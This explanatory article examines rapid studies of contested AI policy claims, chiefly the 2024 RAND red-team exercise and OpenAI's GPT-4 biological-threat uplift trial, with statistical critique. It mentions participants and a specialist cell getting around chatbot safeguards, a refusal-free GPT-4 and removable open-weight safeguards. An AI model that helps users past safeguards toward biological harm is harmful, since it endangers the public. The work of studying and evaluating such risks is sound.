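# Rapid empirical studies commissioned to settle contested AI policy claims

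## What a rapid policy study is and how to judge one

A rapid policy study is an empirical study done in days to months to inform a policy choice that is still open. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders have paid for such studies of artificial intelligence because they had to make decisions that depended on factual claims experts disputed. One such claim is that a chatbot can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Another is that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only a short time. The methods include trials with volunteers, tests that government institutes run on unreleased models, forecasts, opinion polls and reviews of existing evidence.

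Fast research for officials is older than AI. The history in BetterEvaluation's *Rapid evaluation* includes an early landmark, a 1990 United Nations University conference on rapid assessment of health programmes. In the early 2000s, public health researchers moved from "quick and dirty" methods to standard ones, and governments have more recently asked for evidence while a programme is still running instead of years afterwards. One question for such work in the Australian Treasury's *Rapid evaluation to inform urgent decision‑making* is what caveats the findings need. That question is sensible because every evaluator faces a trade-off between rigour, rapidity and relevance, as Marjanovic and Shaw (2025) describe in *Experiential Learning from Rapid Evaluation in Health and Care*.

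Routine benchmarking can look much like a rapid policy study from outside. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and developers run benchmarks at every release, regardless of what governments are deciding. The same test becomes part of a rapid policy study when an official needs the score for a particular decision. However, benchmarks don't measure what people can do with the model's answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that to measure this, researchers have to assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare how they perform. A study that compares people who have an AI model with people who don't is called an uplift study. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they already have, usually the internet. The same paper notes that OpenAI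 has used the word differently, for the improvement of one model version over another.

Much academic research on AI isn't meant to inform a particular decision, so a year's delay does not harm policy. Advocacy aims to influence a decision, but its sponsor has already chosen a side and has little reason to publish a result that favours the other. A rapid policy study can be hard to distinguish from advocacy. For example, a company that tests its own model before release has a real decision to make, but also a financial interest in one of the answers. It helps to know whether the researchers fixed their outcome measure in advance and whether the sponsor could have kept an unwelcome result private.

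A rapid policy study can be judged on its turnaround, conclusiveness and use. Health researchers have a similar checklist, and *Rapid evaluation of service innovations in health and social care* adds rigour to an earlier list of rapidity, responsiveness and relevance.

### Turnaround

Turnaround is the time from commissioning a study to publishing it. Sponsors often do not disclose when they commissioned the work, so turnaround then has to be measured from the start of fieldwork, which makes the study look faster than it was. Whether a study is fast enough depends on the date of the decision. Two months is too slow for a minister who signs an order in six weeks, while a year may be fast enough for a treaty. Turnaround can also overstate how long ministers waited for the evidence, since a government institute may brief them well before it publishes a report.

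### Conclusiveness

A study is conclusive if its result can distinguish an answer that would justify acting from one that would not. Whether it can is a statistical question, and a hypothetical trial is enough to illustrate the concepts.

Researchers recruit 128 people with little or no training in the field and randomly divide them into two groups of 64. One group can use a chatbot and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Past experience suggests that about 10% of people succeed at the task with the internet alone, and the sponsor has decided that a rise to 20% would justify a restriction. In the study, 10 people with the chatbot succeed (15.6%) and 6 without it do (9.4%), a difference of about 6 percentage points.

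The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbot had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. Here it is about 0.28. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so they would report "no significant uplift". Because the calculation assumes that there is no effect, it cannot yield the probability that there is none, so 0.28 does not mean a 28% chance that the chatbot is useless. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this misreading first among 25 common ones in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The mistake is easy to make with real AI studies too. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 RAND exercise as finding no significant uplift across 15 teams, with a p-value of 0.64.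 A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

The confidence interval is more useful to an official. A 95% confidence interval contains the effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data, meaning that a test of any one of them would give a p-value above 0.05. In the invented trial, it runs from about −5 to +18 percentage points. This range includes both zero and the ten-point rise that the sponsor feared. The result is an inconclusive null, which means that the trial found no significant effect but cannot rule out one large enough to matter for the decision.

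The trial's small size made such an outcome likely. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. With 64 people in each group, the power to detect a rise from 10% to 20% is only about 36%, so the trial would miss a doubling of the success rate almost two times in three. Reaching 90% power takes about 265 people in each group. If the sponsor pays for that larger trial, and 29 people succeed with the chatbot and 26 without it, the headline is again "no significant uplift", but the interval now runs from about −4 to +6 points, which excludes a ten-point rise. An official could reasonably drop the restriction based on the larger trial, but not the smaller one.

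Power is used to plan a study. Once the data are in, Greenland and colleagues advise readers to look at the interval, which excludes an effect only if the assumptions behind it hold. Uplift studies can violate those assumptions in several ways. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how companies report tests of chemical and biological capability, points out that search engines now contain AI, that people in the internet-only group can consult a chatbot after hours, and that participants who know each other may talk. Each of these gives the comparison group some of the treatment and shrinks the measured difference, so even a large trial can produce a narrow interval around an estimate that is too low. The standard also asks companies to state what their uplift experiment did and did not have the power to show.

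A study may find no significant effect because it was too small to detect one. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients although the reported calculation called for 1,800. If the difference that doctors cared about was real, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed for differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland thought it reasonable to refuse a new drug until someone shows that it works. They were less comfortable with the same reasoning in public health, where "no evidence of harm" is used as a reason to do nothing. Their examples included the possible transmission of BSE from cows.

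Several inconclusive null results in a row are not reassuring either. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks reached statistical significance, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because so many single trials had seemed to fail. Greenland and colleagues give a simpler example in which five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10, yield a combined p-value of 0.01.

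*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues for "description over power" rather than for making uplift studies conclusive in this sense. It claims that nobody currently uses such studies for a go/no-go decision, and that a rich account of how AI changes people's work at the bench is worth more than one yes-or-no inference. That seems right for a pilot. The argument is weaker where a company has set a safety threshold, a capability level at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards, because someone at the company must then decide whether the model has reached it.

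### Use

A study can be prompt and conclusive and still have no effect on the decision. Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how officials use social science, supplied much of the vocabulary for what happens to research in government. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) summarizes her scheme. In instrumental use, officials apply a finding directly to a decision. In conceptual use, research changes how they think about a problem, perhaps without altering any particular choice. In tactical use, people cite research to support or attack a position, often one they already held. Other scholars add symbolic use, in which an agency collects evidence with no real intention of heeding it, sometimes to delay.

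Sponsors of rapid studies hope for instrumental use, and Weiss thought that hope "wildly optimistic". AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper of that title, gives the conditions that she believed had to coincide before commissioned research could decide a choice:

- a well-defined decision, and people with the authority to make it;
- an issue that depends at least partly on information, and someone who has identified which information;
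- findings that fit the circumstances of the choice and are clear-cut, firmly supported and powerful;
- delivery while the decision-makers are still wrestling with the question;
- results that they can understand and that do not run against strong political interests.

A rapid study can be designed to meet the condition on timing. But an inconclusive null result fails the condition on clear-cut findings however fast it arrives, and no research method does much about political interests. Weiss accepted that studies occasionally affect decisions directly, though mostly narrow, low-level decisions. The National Research Council gives a few examples of nearly automatic use, such as the census counts that determine how many seats each American state has in Congress, and calls them uncommon. An AI company that sets a safety threshold is attempting something similar, because it fixes the consequence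 of a test result before the test. This is less automatic than the census because the company usually judges for itself whether the evidence meets the threshold.

Tactical use can do some good. The National Research Council observes that once one party argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore, and over time science gains a larger place in the argument. The same chapter warns that Weiss's categories are hard to apply to real cases. The boundaries blur, and nobody can directly observe an official's reasoning. Outsiders can only check documents to see whether a decision-maker cited the study, whether the citation came before or after the choice, and whether the position changed. A citation alone doesn't show whether the study changed the decision-maker's mind or merely supported a view they already held.

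### What a quick, weak study is worth

Faster studies are usually statistically weaker, and value-of-information analysis puts speed and statistical strength on one scale. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) defines the expected value of sample information as the expected benefit of collecting a specific dataset. In a choice between policies, that benefit comes from a lower chance of choosing the wrong one. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

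Suppose restricting an AI model would cause a loss of 10, and leaving it unrestricted would cause a loss of 100 if the feared claim is true. If the government puts the probability of the claim at 5%, inaction has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5. That is less than 10, so without further evidence the government should not restrict the model. Restricting is the better choice only when the probability exceeds 10%.

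With perfect information, the government would restrict only when the claim was true, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and no study can be worth more. Real studies make errors, so we assume that each has a 5% false-positive rate, that the large and small trials have the 90% and 36% power given above, and that the government restricts after a positive result and otherwise does nothing.

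| | Cost of justified restriction | Cost of needless restriction | Cost of missed harm | Total expected cost | Value of the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No study | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Perfect information | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Study with 90% power | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 1.425 | about 3.6 |
| Study with 36% power | 0.18 | 0.475 | 3.2 | 3.855 | about 1.1 |

Almost the whole gap between the two studies comes from missed harm. The weaker study is worth roughly a third as much as the stronger one. If the weaker study is sure to arrive in time and a late study is worth nothing, the stronger one is the better choice only if there is more than about a 32% chance (1.145 ÷ 3.575) that the decision will still be open when it is finished. This calculation leaves out the cost of the studies, which would favour the small one a little more.

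The same study can be worthless to one official and valuable to another. In the example, an official who initially gives the claim a 1% probability, instead of 5%, would raise it to about 7% after a positive result from the weaker study. That is still below the 10% at which restriction becomes worthwhile, so no result from that study could change the decision. A positive result from the stronger study would raise the same official's estimate to about 15%, which is above the threshold.

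A standard of proof that suits scientists may not suit officials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance cut-off for novel causal claims at 0.005, ten times stricter than the convention, to keep false findings out of the literature. In the invented trials, that cut-off reduces the small trial's power from 36% to about 11% and its value from 1.1 to about 0.5. The large trial's value drops from 3.6 to about 3.0. Both lose value because a miss is assumed to be ten times as harmful as a restriction, so the extra misses outweigh the avoided false alarms. Under other assumptions about harm the answer could reverse, and how much evidence policy should wait for is itself disputed.

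A late study can miss the decision it was meant to inform, and harm can also occur while the decision waits. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two tests of hypothetical chemicals, one that costs $5,000 and takes one year and a more precise one that costs $5 million and takes five. In one scenario, the regulator starts out knowing very little about the chemical and acts only when confident that a risk exceeds a fixed target. If both tests were instant, the precise test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion. Counting the harm done during the wait reduced those values to $23.1 billion for the precise test and $28.9 billion for the quick one. In two other scenarios, where the regulator began with a better idea of the toxicity, the slow test was still worth more after counting the delay, before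 subtracting the cost of testing. The result supports quick, rough studies when little is known and people are exposed in the meantime, but it doesn't justify small samples in general.

### Why results on AI age quickly

AI developers replace their models within months, so a careful study can appear after the model it tested has left the market. A five-year study of a chemical's toxicity doesn't have this problem, because the toxicity doesn't change during testing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into a single capabilities index. GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

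Research publishing does not keep that pace. The relevant figure for a rapid study is model age at publication, the time between the release of the newest model tested and the publication of the results. In the 40 records that *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined, the newest model was typically about nine months old at publication, long enough for the lead on Epoch's index to change about five times. That sample was hand-picked, so the figure is a rough guide. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) calculated the lag for 5,775 records, from the release of the newest model family each study named to the quarter in which the study appeared. The mean lag was about six quarters by the second quarter of 2026. It grew by about 0.3 of a quarter each quarter, or by about 0.67 on the pessimistic assumption that every study had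 used the earliest release of each family it named.

Some of the lag exists before the fieldwork begins. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, found that the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model on Epoch's index at the time of evaluation. The gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score. Perhaps researchers who record dates also choose newer models, or perhaps the audit assigned some undated evaluations too late a date. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date, and without one a reader cannot work out how outdated the models already were when they were tested.

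*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* separates a historical measurement, which stays valid for the system tested, from an inference about what AI can do now, which needs updating. How well that inference holds up over time depends on the result. If an older model gave novices substantial help, a more capable successor probably can too, unless its developer has added safeguards that block the help. A null result for the older model is much weaker evidence about its successor. Even for the older model, a null result depends on elicitation, the researchers' effort to get the model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or removing refusals.

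## The 2024 exercises on planning a biological attack

In 2023, American legislators were considering whether AI companies should have to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. One argument for requiring this was that chatbots could help people carry out a biological attack, a claim experts disputed. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each ran an experiment on part of that claim and published the results in January 2024. Both tested models from 2023, which developers have since replaced with far more capable ones, so the results are not an estimate of today's risk.

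### The claim and the reply

Some of the earliest evidence came from a class at MIT. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which people without scientific training tested whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four people each spent an hour questioning GPT-4 and other chatbots. The chatbots answered most questions freely and pointed the groups to candidate viruses and published methods. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified them. But they conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process of reliably causing a pandemic. Among other measures, they recommended that outside specialists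 evaluate new models before public release.

The exercise had no group that worked without chatbots, so it could not measure uplift. The participants had heard experts discuss biological risks before, and they could use search engines on their own devices during the hour. Soice and colleagues based their paper on what each group reported at the end. They called the method a "qualitative classroom exercise" and distinguished it from a rigorous, pre-registered experiment.

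A month later the claim reached the United States Senate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Judiciary subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. He said current models could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating, he saw a substantial risk that models without proper safeguards would fill in all of them within two to three years. He asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release. Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023).

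Outsiders could not check Anthropic's finding, because Amodei described it only in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest. Secrecy is reasonable for research on weapons, but it left the public relying on the word of a company that sells the technology. His main warning was also a forecast about future models, so a study that found no uplift from 2023 models would not refute it.

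One reply was that the internet already held the same information. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that "this is stuff that you can literally Google and find online". Mouton, Lucas and Guest quote her remark from a December 2023 Politico article in RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what existing technology already allows. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) thought that chatbots could teach dangerous subjects better than search engines do, since they can combine many sources and bring up things a user didn't know to ask about. But he considered it an open question whether 2023 models already did.

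Other sceptics thought information was not the main obstacle. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, told a Senate forum that planning is necessary but not sufficient. Mouton and colleagues illustrate his point with the difference between planning to win an Olympic medal and winning one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to RAND's preliminary report by asking "do you know how to do the hard lab work that's required?", as DailyAI reported. An experiment in which people write plans can test Raji's objection but not LeCun's.

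### How RAND ran its exercise

RAND paid for the study from gifts and operating income and names no outside client. Excerpts from the chat logs show teams working on 16 August and 22 September 2023. A preliminary report followed in October and the final one in January 2024, about five months after the earlier log date. Mouton and colleagues called the two models they tested LLM A and LLM B because they did not want readers to judge a particular product by a few examples. They say only that the models were available in summer 2023, so the models were at least four months old when the final report was published.

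The exercise used a red team, people who act as attackers to find out what an attacker could do. Twelve "cells" of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In the four scenarios, the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random and gave them seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member. Each cell wrote a plan, and nobody did laboratory work.

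RAND suggested that each cell include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with experience of language models. The exercise therefore tested whether a chatbot helps a fairly capable team, whereas Amodei was concerned that chatbots would enable a wider range of people to attempt an attack.

Four experts in biology and four in security judged the plans. Each expert scored every plan on their own field from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), then attended a two-day meeting at which the lowest and highest scorers explained their scores before everyone scored again. RAND combined each plan's biological and operational scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which penalises lopsided plans. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with 3 and 3 gets 3.0.

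These are the viability scores that Mouton and colleagues report for the 12 main cells:

| | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only cells (p = 0.64). That p-value covers only these 12 cells, although the 2026 paper cited in the previous section attributes it to all 15 teams. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, which starts at 7.

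The chat logs and debriefings suggest why LLM A made so little difference. It refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. One cell said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers, and getting a useful one could take several attempts. Users' impressions of its helpfulness were a poor guide to their results. The LLM B cell in scenario 1 said it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the 12. RAND did not test any model whose safeguards had been removed, so the scores reflect both the models' knowledge and their developers' restrictions. This is a serious gap for an official deciding about open-weight models, because users can often remove those models' safeguards.

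RAND also ran three extra cells, all in scenario 3. Two had people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Although they had a chatbot, they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 plans. RAND had no similar cell working with the internet alone, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot helped them. Later trials, at computers and in laboratories, compared novices who had a chatbot with novices who had only the internet.

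The third extra cell scored 5.24, the highest of all. RAND added it during the exercise, after seeing the main cells struggle to get useful help from the models, and staffed it with people skilled at getting around safeguards. But according to Mouton and colleagues, its members got their biology mostly from carefully reading the academic literature and did not rely on the model for the tactics at the centre of their plan. They also finished late, so only four experts scored their plan and it never went through the two-day meeting, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 points on average. The same reduction would have left this plan at about 4.7, behind the best of the main cells.

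### What RAND's null result could exclude

Since Mouton and colleagues published every cell's score, a reader can work out the confidence interval that they left out. The variance of the scores is 0.340 among the four internet-only cells and 0.990 among the eight cells with a model. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(0.340 ÷ 4 + 0.990 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.46 points.

Dividing the difference of −0.22 by this figure gives −0.49, which matches the t-value in the report. For samples this small, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −1.25 to +0.80 points. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with the model having made plans anywhere from more than a point worse to 0.8 points better.

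RAND says that its sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, which is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were exactly that size, the observed difference would fall short of significance about half the time, so the statistical power would be only about 50%. For 80% power, the true effect would have to be about 1.4 points. RAND also estimates that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many cells. On the figures above, that difference would need about 16 times as many cells to reach significance, and more than 30 times as many for 80% power.

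Whether this null result is inconclusive depends on what an official is worried about. Adding 0.8 points to the internet-only average gives 4.3, which is still a plan with multiple flaws on RAND's scale. Reaching 7 would take a rise of about 3.5 points, far outside the interval. RAND therefore has decent evidence that these models, with their safeguards on, did not turn such teams into competent attackers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. RAND also did not say in advance how large an improvement would matter.

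The interval is also sensitive to individual cells, since only four were internet-only. The one in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and scored lowest of the four. Without scenario 4, the cells with a model trail by 0.57 points instead of 0.22. Comparing cells within each scenario, to account for differences in difficulty, widens the interval to about −1.4 to +1.0. For LLM A alone, the higher-scoring of the two models, the interval is about −1.8 to +2.0, which is too wide to rule out much.

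Mouton and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They thought that who was in a cell mattered more than whether it had a chatbot, and they list reasons why the exercise could have found nothing even if the models were dangerous, such as participants being unable to imitate real attackers convincingly. They write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But they also state in their key findings that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' capability, and 12 cells are too few to establish that.

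### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI ran its study for its own purposes, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. It wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn it when a model began to give people more access to dangerous information than the internet does. OpenAI published the results on 31 January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It gave no dates for the commissioning or the fieldwork, so the turnaround is unknown. The study tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was about seven months old at publication. GPT-4 had been on public sale since March 2023, so the study came too late to inform the decision to release it.

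Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, trained the participants and graded the answers. It had also supplied 18 of RAND's 45 red-team members, and two of RAND's eight judges had ties to the firm. The two studies had different sponsors, but this overlap means they were not fully independent of each other.

The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks covering successive stages of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that no participant would learn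 how to make any one weapon. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participant found it.

With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students, though OpenAI suspected that this was partly because chatbots tend to write long answers. The company found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty. None of the differences was statistically significant after the correction described below.

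The results don't show whether GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the two groups used different versions of it. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, under supervision at a secure site. The students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 could come from the expertise, the missing refusals or chance.

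A larger sample would have helped, but it would have cost more. OpenAI deliberately kept the sample small to limit the number of people who practised finding dangerous information, and it acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI's claim that none of its results were statistically significant depends on how it accounted for the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

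The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI used the correction but did not state the number it divided by. If it was 50, the correction greatly reduced statistical power. With 25 people in each group, an effect that would be detected 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 would be detected only about 24% of the time at 0.001.

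In a footnote, OpenAI added that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons, the difference would have been significant. OpenAI did not specify in the footnote whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, centred his criticism on that footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tests many unrelated hypotheses and reports whichever one succeeds. OpenAI, he said, had one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate, and one simple test would have answered it. In his view the company had, probably by accident, made a real effect look like noise, the reverse of the usual statistical abuse. He also complained that OpenAI did not name its statistical test, but the appendix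 lists it as a one-sided t-test.

Marcus is right that 50 separate comparisons are a poor way to answer a question about overall accuracy. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are related, as accuracy and completeness surely are. But OpenAI listed five measures and did not say it had chosen total accuracy as the main one before seeing the data. A critic who singles out total accuracy afterwards is still choosing among several results, though the choice is natural. Marcus's proposal to repeat the study with more experts and a single test registered in advance deals with this problem.

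Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI found that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on every task. He also described the result on one task, where 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it, as a fourfold increase. If GPT-4 had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 17% of the time.

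OpenAI had questioned its own reliance on statistical significance. It wrote that modern statistical methods mostly aim to limit false positives, but that in tests of dangerous capabilities a false negative may be far more harmful. By that reasoning, a tripwire should have a looser significance threshold than ordinary science, but the Bonferroni correction makes the threshold stricter.

The range of plausible effects is more useful here than the argument over significance. OpenAI does not give this range for total accuracy, but the footnote limits how wide it can be. If the footnote refers to the experts and to the one-sided test, the standard error is at most about 0.52 points, and the 95% interval is at most about −0.2 to +1.9. The study could then rule out a two-point rise in the experts' accuracy but not a one-point rise. OpenAI admitted that it didn't know how large a rise would be dangerous,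 so it could not say whether its tripwire had been reached.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. RAND's teams and OpenAI's students both used models with safeguards, and both groups' results are consistent with the models giving little or no help. The larger gain in OpenAI's study was among experts using a model that didn't refuse requests, which RAND didn't test. The studies also used different tasks and scoring scales, so their scores can't be compared directly.

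### Walsh's critique

Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March, thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan, yet it said in its press release that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state actors. OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, but described the result as uplift in "biological threat creation".

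Walsh also criticised the scoring. RAND could give two plans the same score even if they failed for entirely different reasons, and those reasons would help someone designing defences. OpenAI gave participants no credit for later steps once they had missed an early one, so someone who got nearly everything right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. OpenAI argued that failing a basic step would make the later steps impossible. But the rule may still hide partial help from a chatbot, which would be a flaw in a test meant to give early warning.

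Walsh noted that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants. That applies to OpenAI's results, but in RAND's exercise the cells with a model did worse, so a larger study with the same difference would have suggested that chatbots hinder attackers.

He doubted that either result would generalise. RAND had not named its models, so nobody could relate the findings to a model's characteristics or repeat the test on the same system. His objection that OpenAI had used a single scenario was not quite fair, because its five tasks involved five different agents. But he was right that OpenAI's narrow questions were easier to grade and covered less ground than RAND's open-ended plans.

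Walsh's last concern was who should pay for the research. A company that funds research on its own model has a conflict of interest, while a nonprofit or a university may not get access to unreleased or modified versions. Each of the two studies had one of these problems. OpenAI could provide a GPT-4 without refusals but had an interest in a reassuring answer. RAND tested only models with their safeguards in place, though it had no product to protect.

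### How the press and advocates cited the studies

RAND's preliminary report included troubling chatbot answers but did not compare them with the internet. RAND told readers in its newsletter of 17 October 2023, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?*, that chatbots could produce concerning outputs and that it "remains to be seen" whether these went beyond what was already online. People who favoured faster AI development criticised the report, according to DailyAI, and LeCun's question about laboratory work was part of this criticism. The final report, published in January 2024, found no significant difference, and DailyAI covered it under the heading "We're OK for now".

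Coverage of OpenAI's study was mostly reassuring too. Bloomberg, in a passage that Marcus quotes, reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, called the additional risk negligible. Gizmodo reported a gain of 0.88 points out of 10 as "an 8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon". That is not the percentage increase, which depends on how well people scored without GPT-4, and the participants only produced written answers. At least one news report mentioned the footnote. According to a blog post that quotes the report, *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, it said that GPT-4 gave all participants a significant advantage in total accuracy, which is more definite than OpenAI's wording supports.

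The reassuring version also spread among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. On LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, one post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. Its author pointed out that the sample was too small to detect small effects and that safeguards probably held the students back, and later added a note about Marcus's objection. The title still read "no effect", although OpenAI had reported a mild, inconclusive uplift. Marcus found the same numbers alarming and stressed that one malicious expert would be enough.

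The final results came too late for the main American decision of 2023, an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October, when RAND had published only its preliminary report. As Mouton and colleagues describe it, the order required companies with the most advanced models to test whether those models could help produce biological weapons and to report the findings to the government. The US government did consider this evidence in its 2024 report on open-weight models.

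RAND published on the subject again after the January report. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, released on the last day of 2025, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may have created a false sense of security, because the assessments are based on the assumption that would-be attackers need hands-on knowledge that a chatbot can't put into words. Their evidence is conversations with three models from 2024, all more than a year old by then but newer than those in RAND's earlier exercise. The conversations show what a chatbot will explain. Without a comparison group, they can't show how much better a person would do with the chatbot than with the internet, a limitation the 2023 MIT class shared.

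## Trials of novices answering biology questions on a computer

An AI company that releases a new model every few months cannot run a seven-week exercise like RAND's for each one. By 2025, companies relied mostly on two cheaper methods. One is the benchmark, which software can mark. The other is a trial in which people spend between a few hours and two days on a long written task, with or without a chatbot, and graders score the result against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains. Neither needs a laboratory, and a company can repeat both on its next model and compare the scores.

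*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg noted that only this kind of test allows easy comparison between companies and over time.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's testing published at release, Anthropic separates rule-out tests from rule-in tests. In a rule-out test, the company concludes that the model lacks a dangerous capability only if it scores below a set threshold. A rule-in test must show that the model has the capability, which usually requires a trial with people and is much harder to run. Question sets are better suited to ruling a capability out. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little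 risk, but a high score is ambiguous.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

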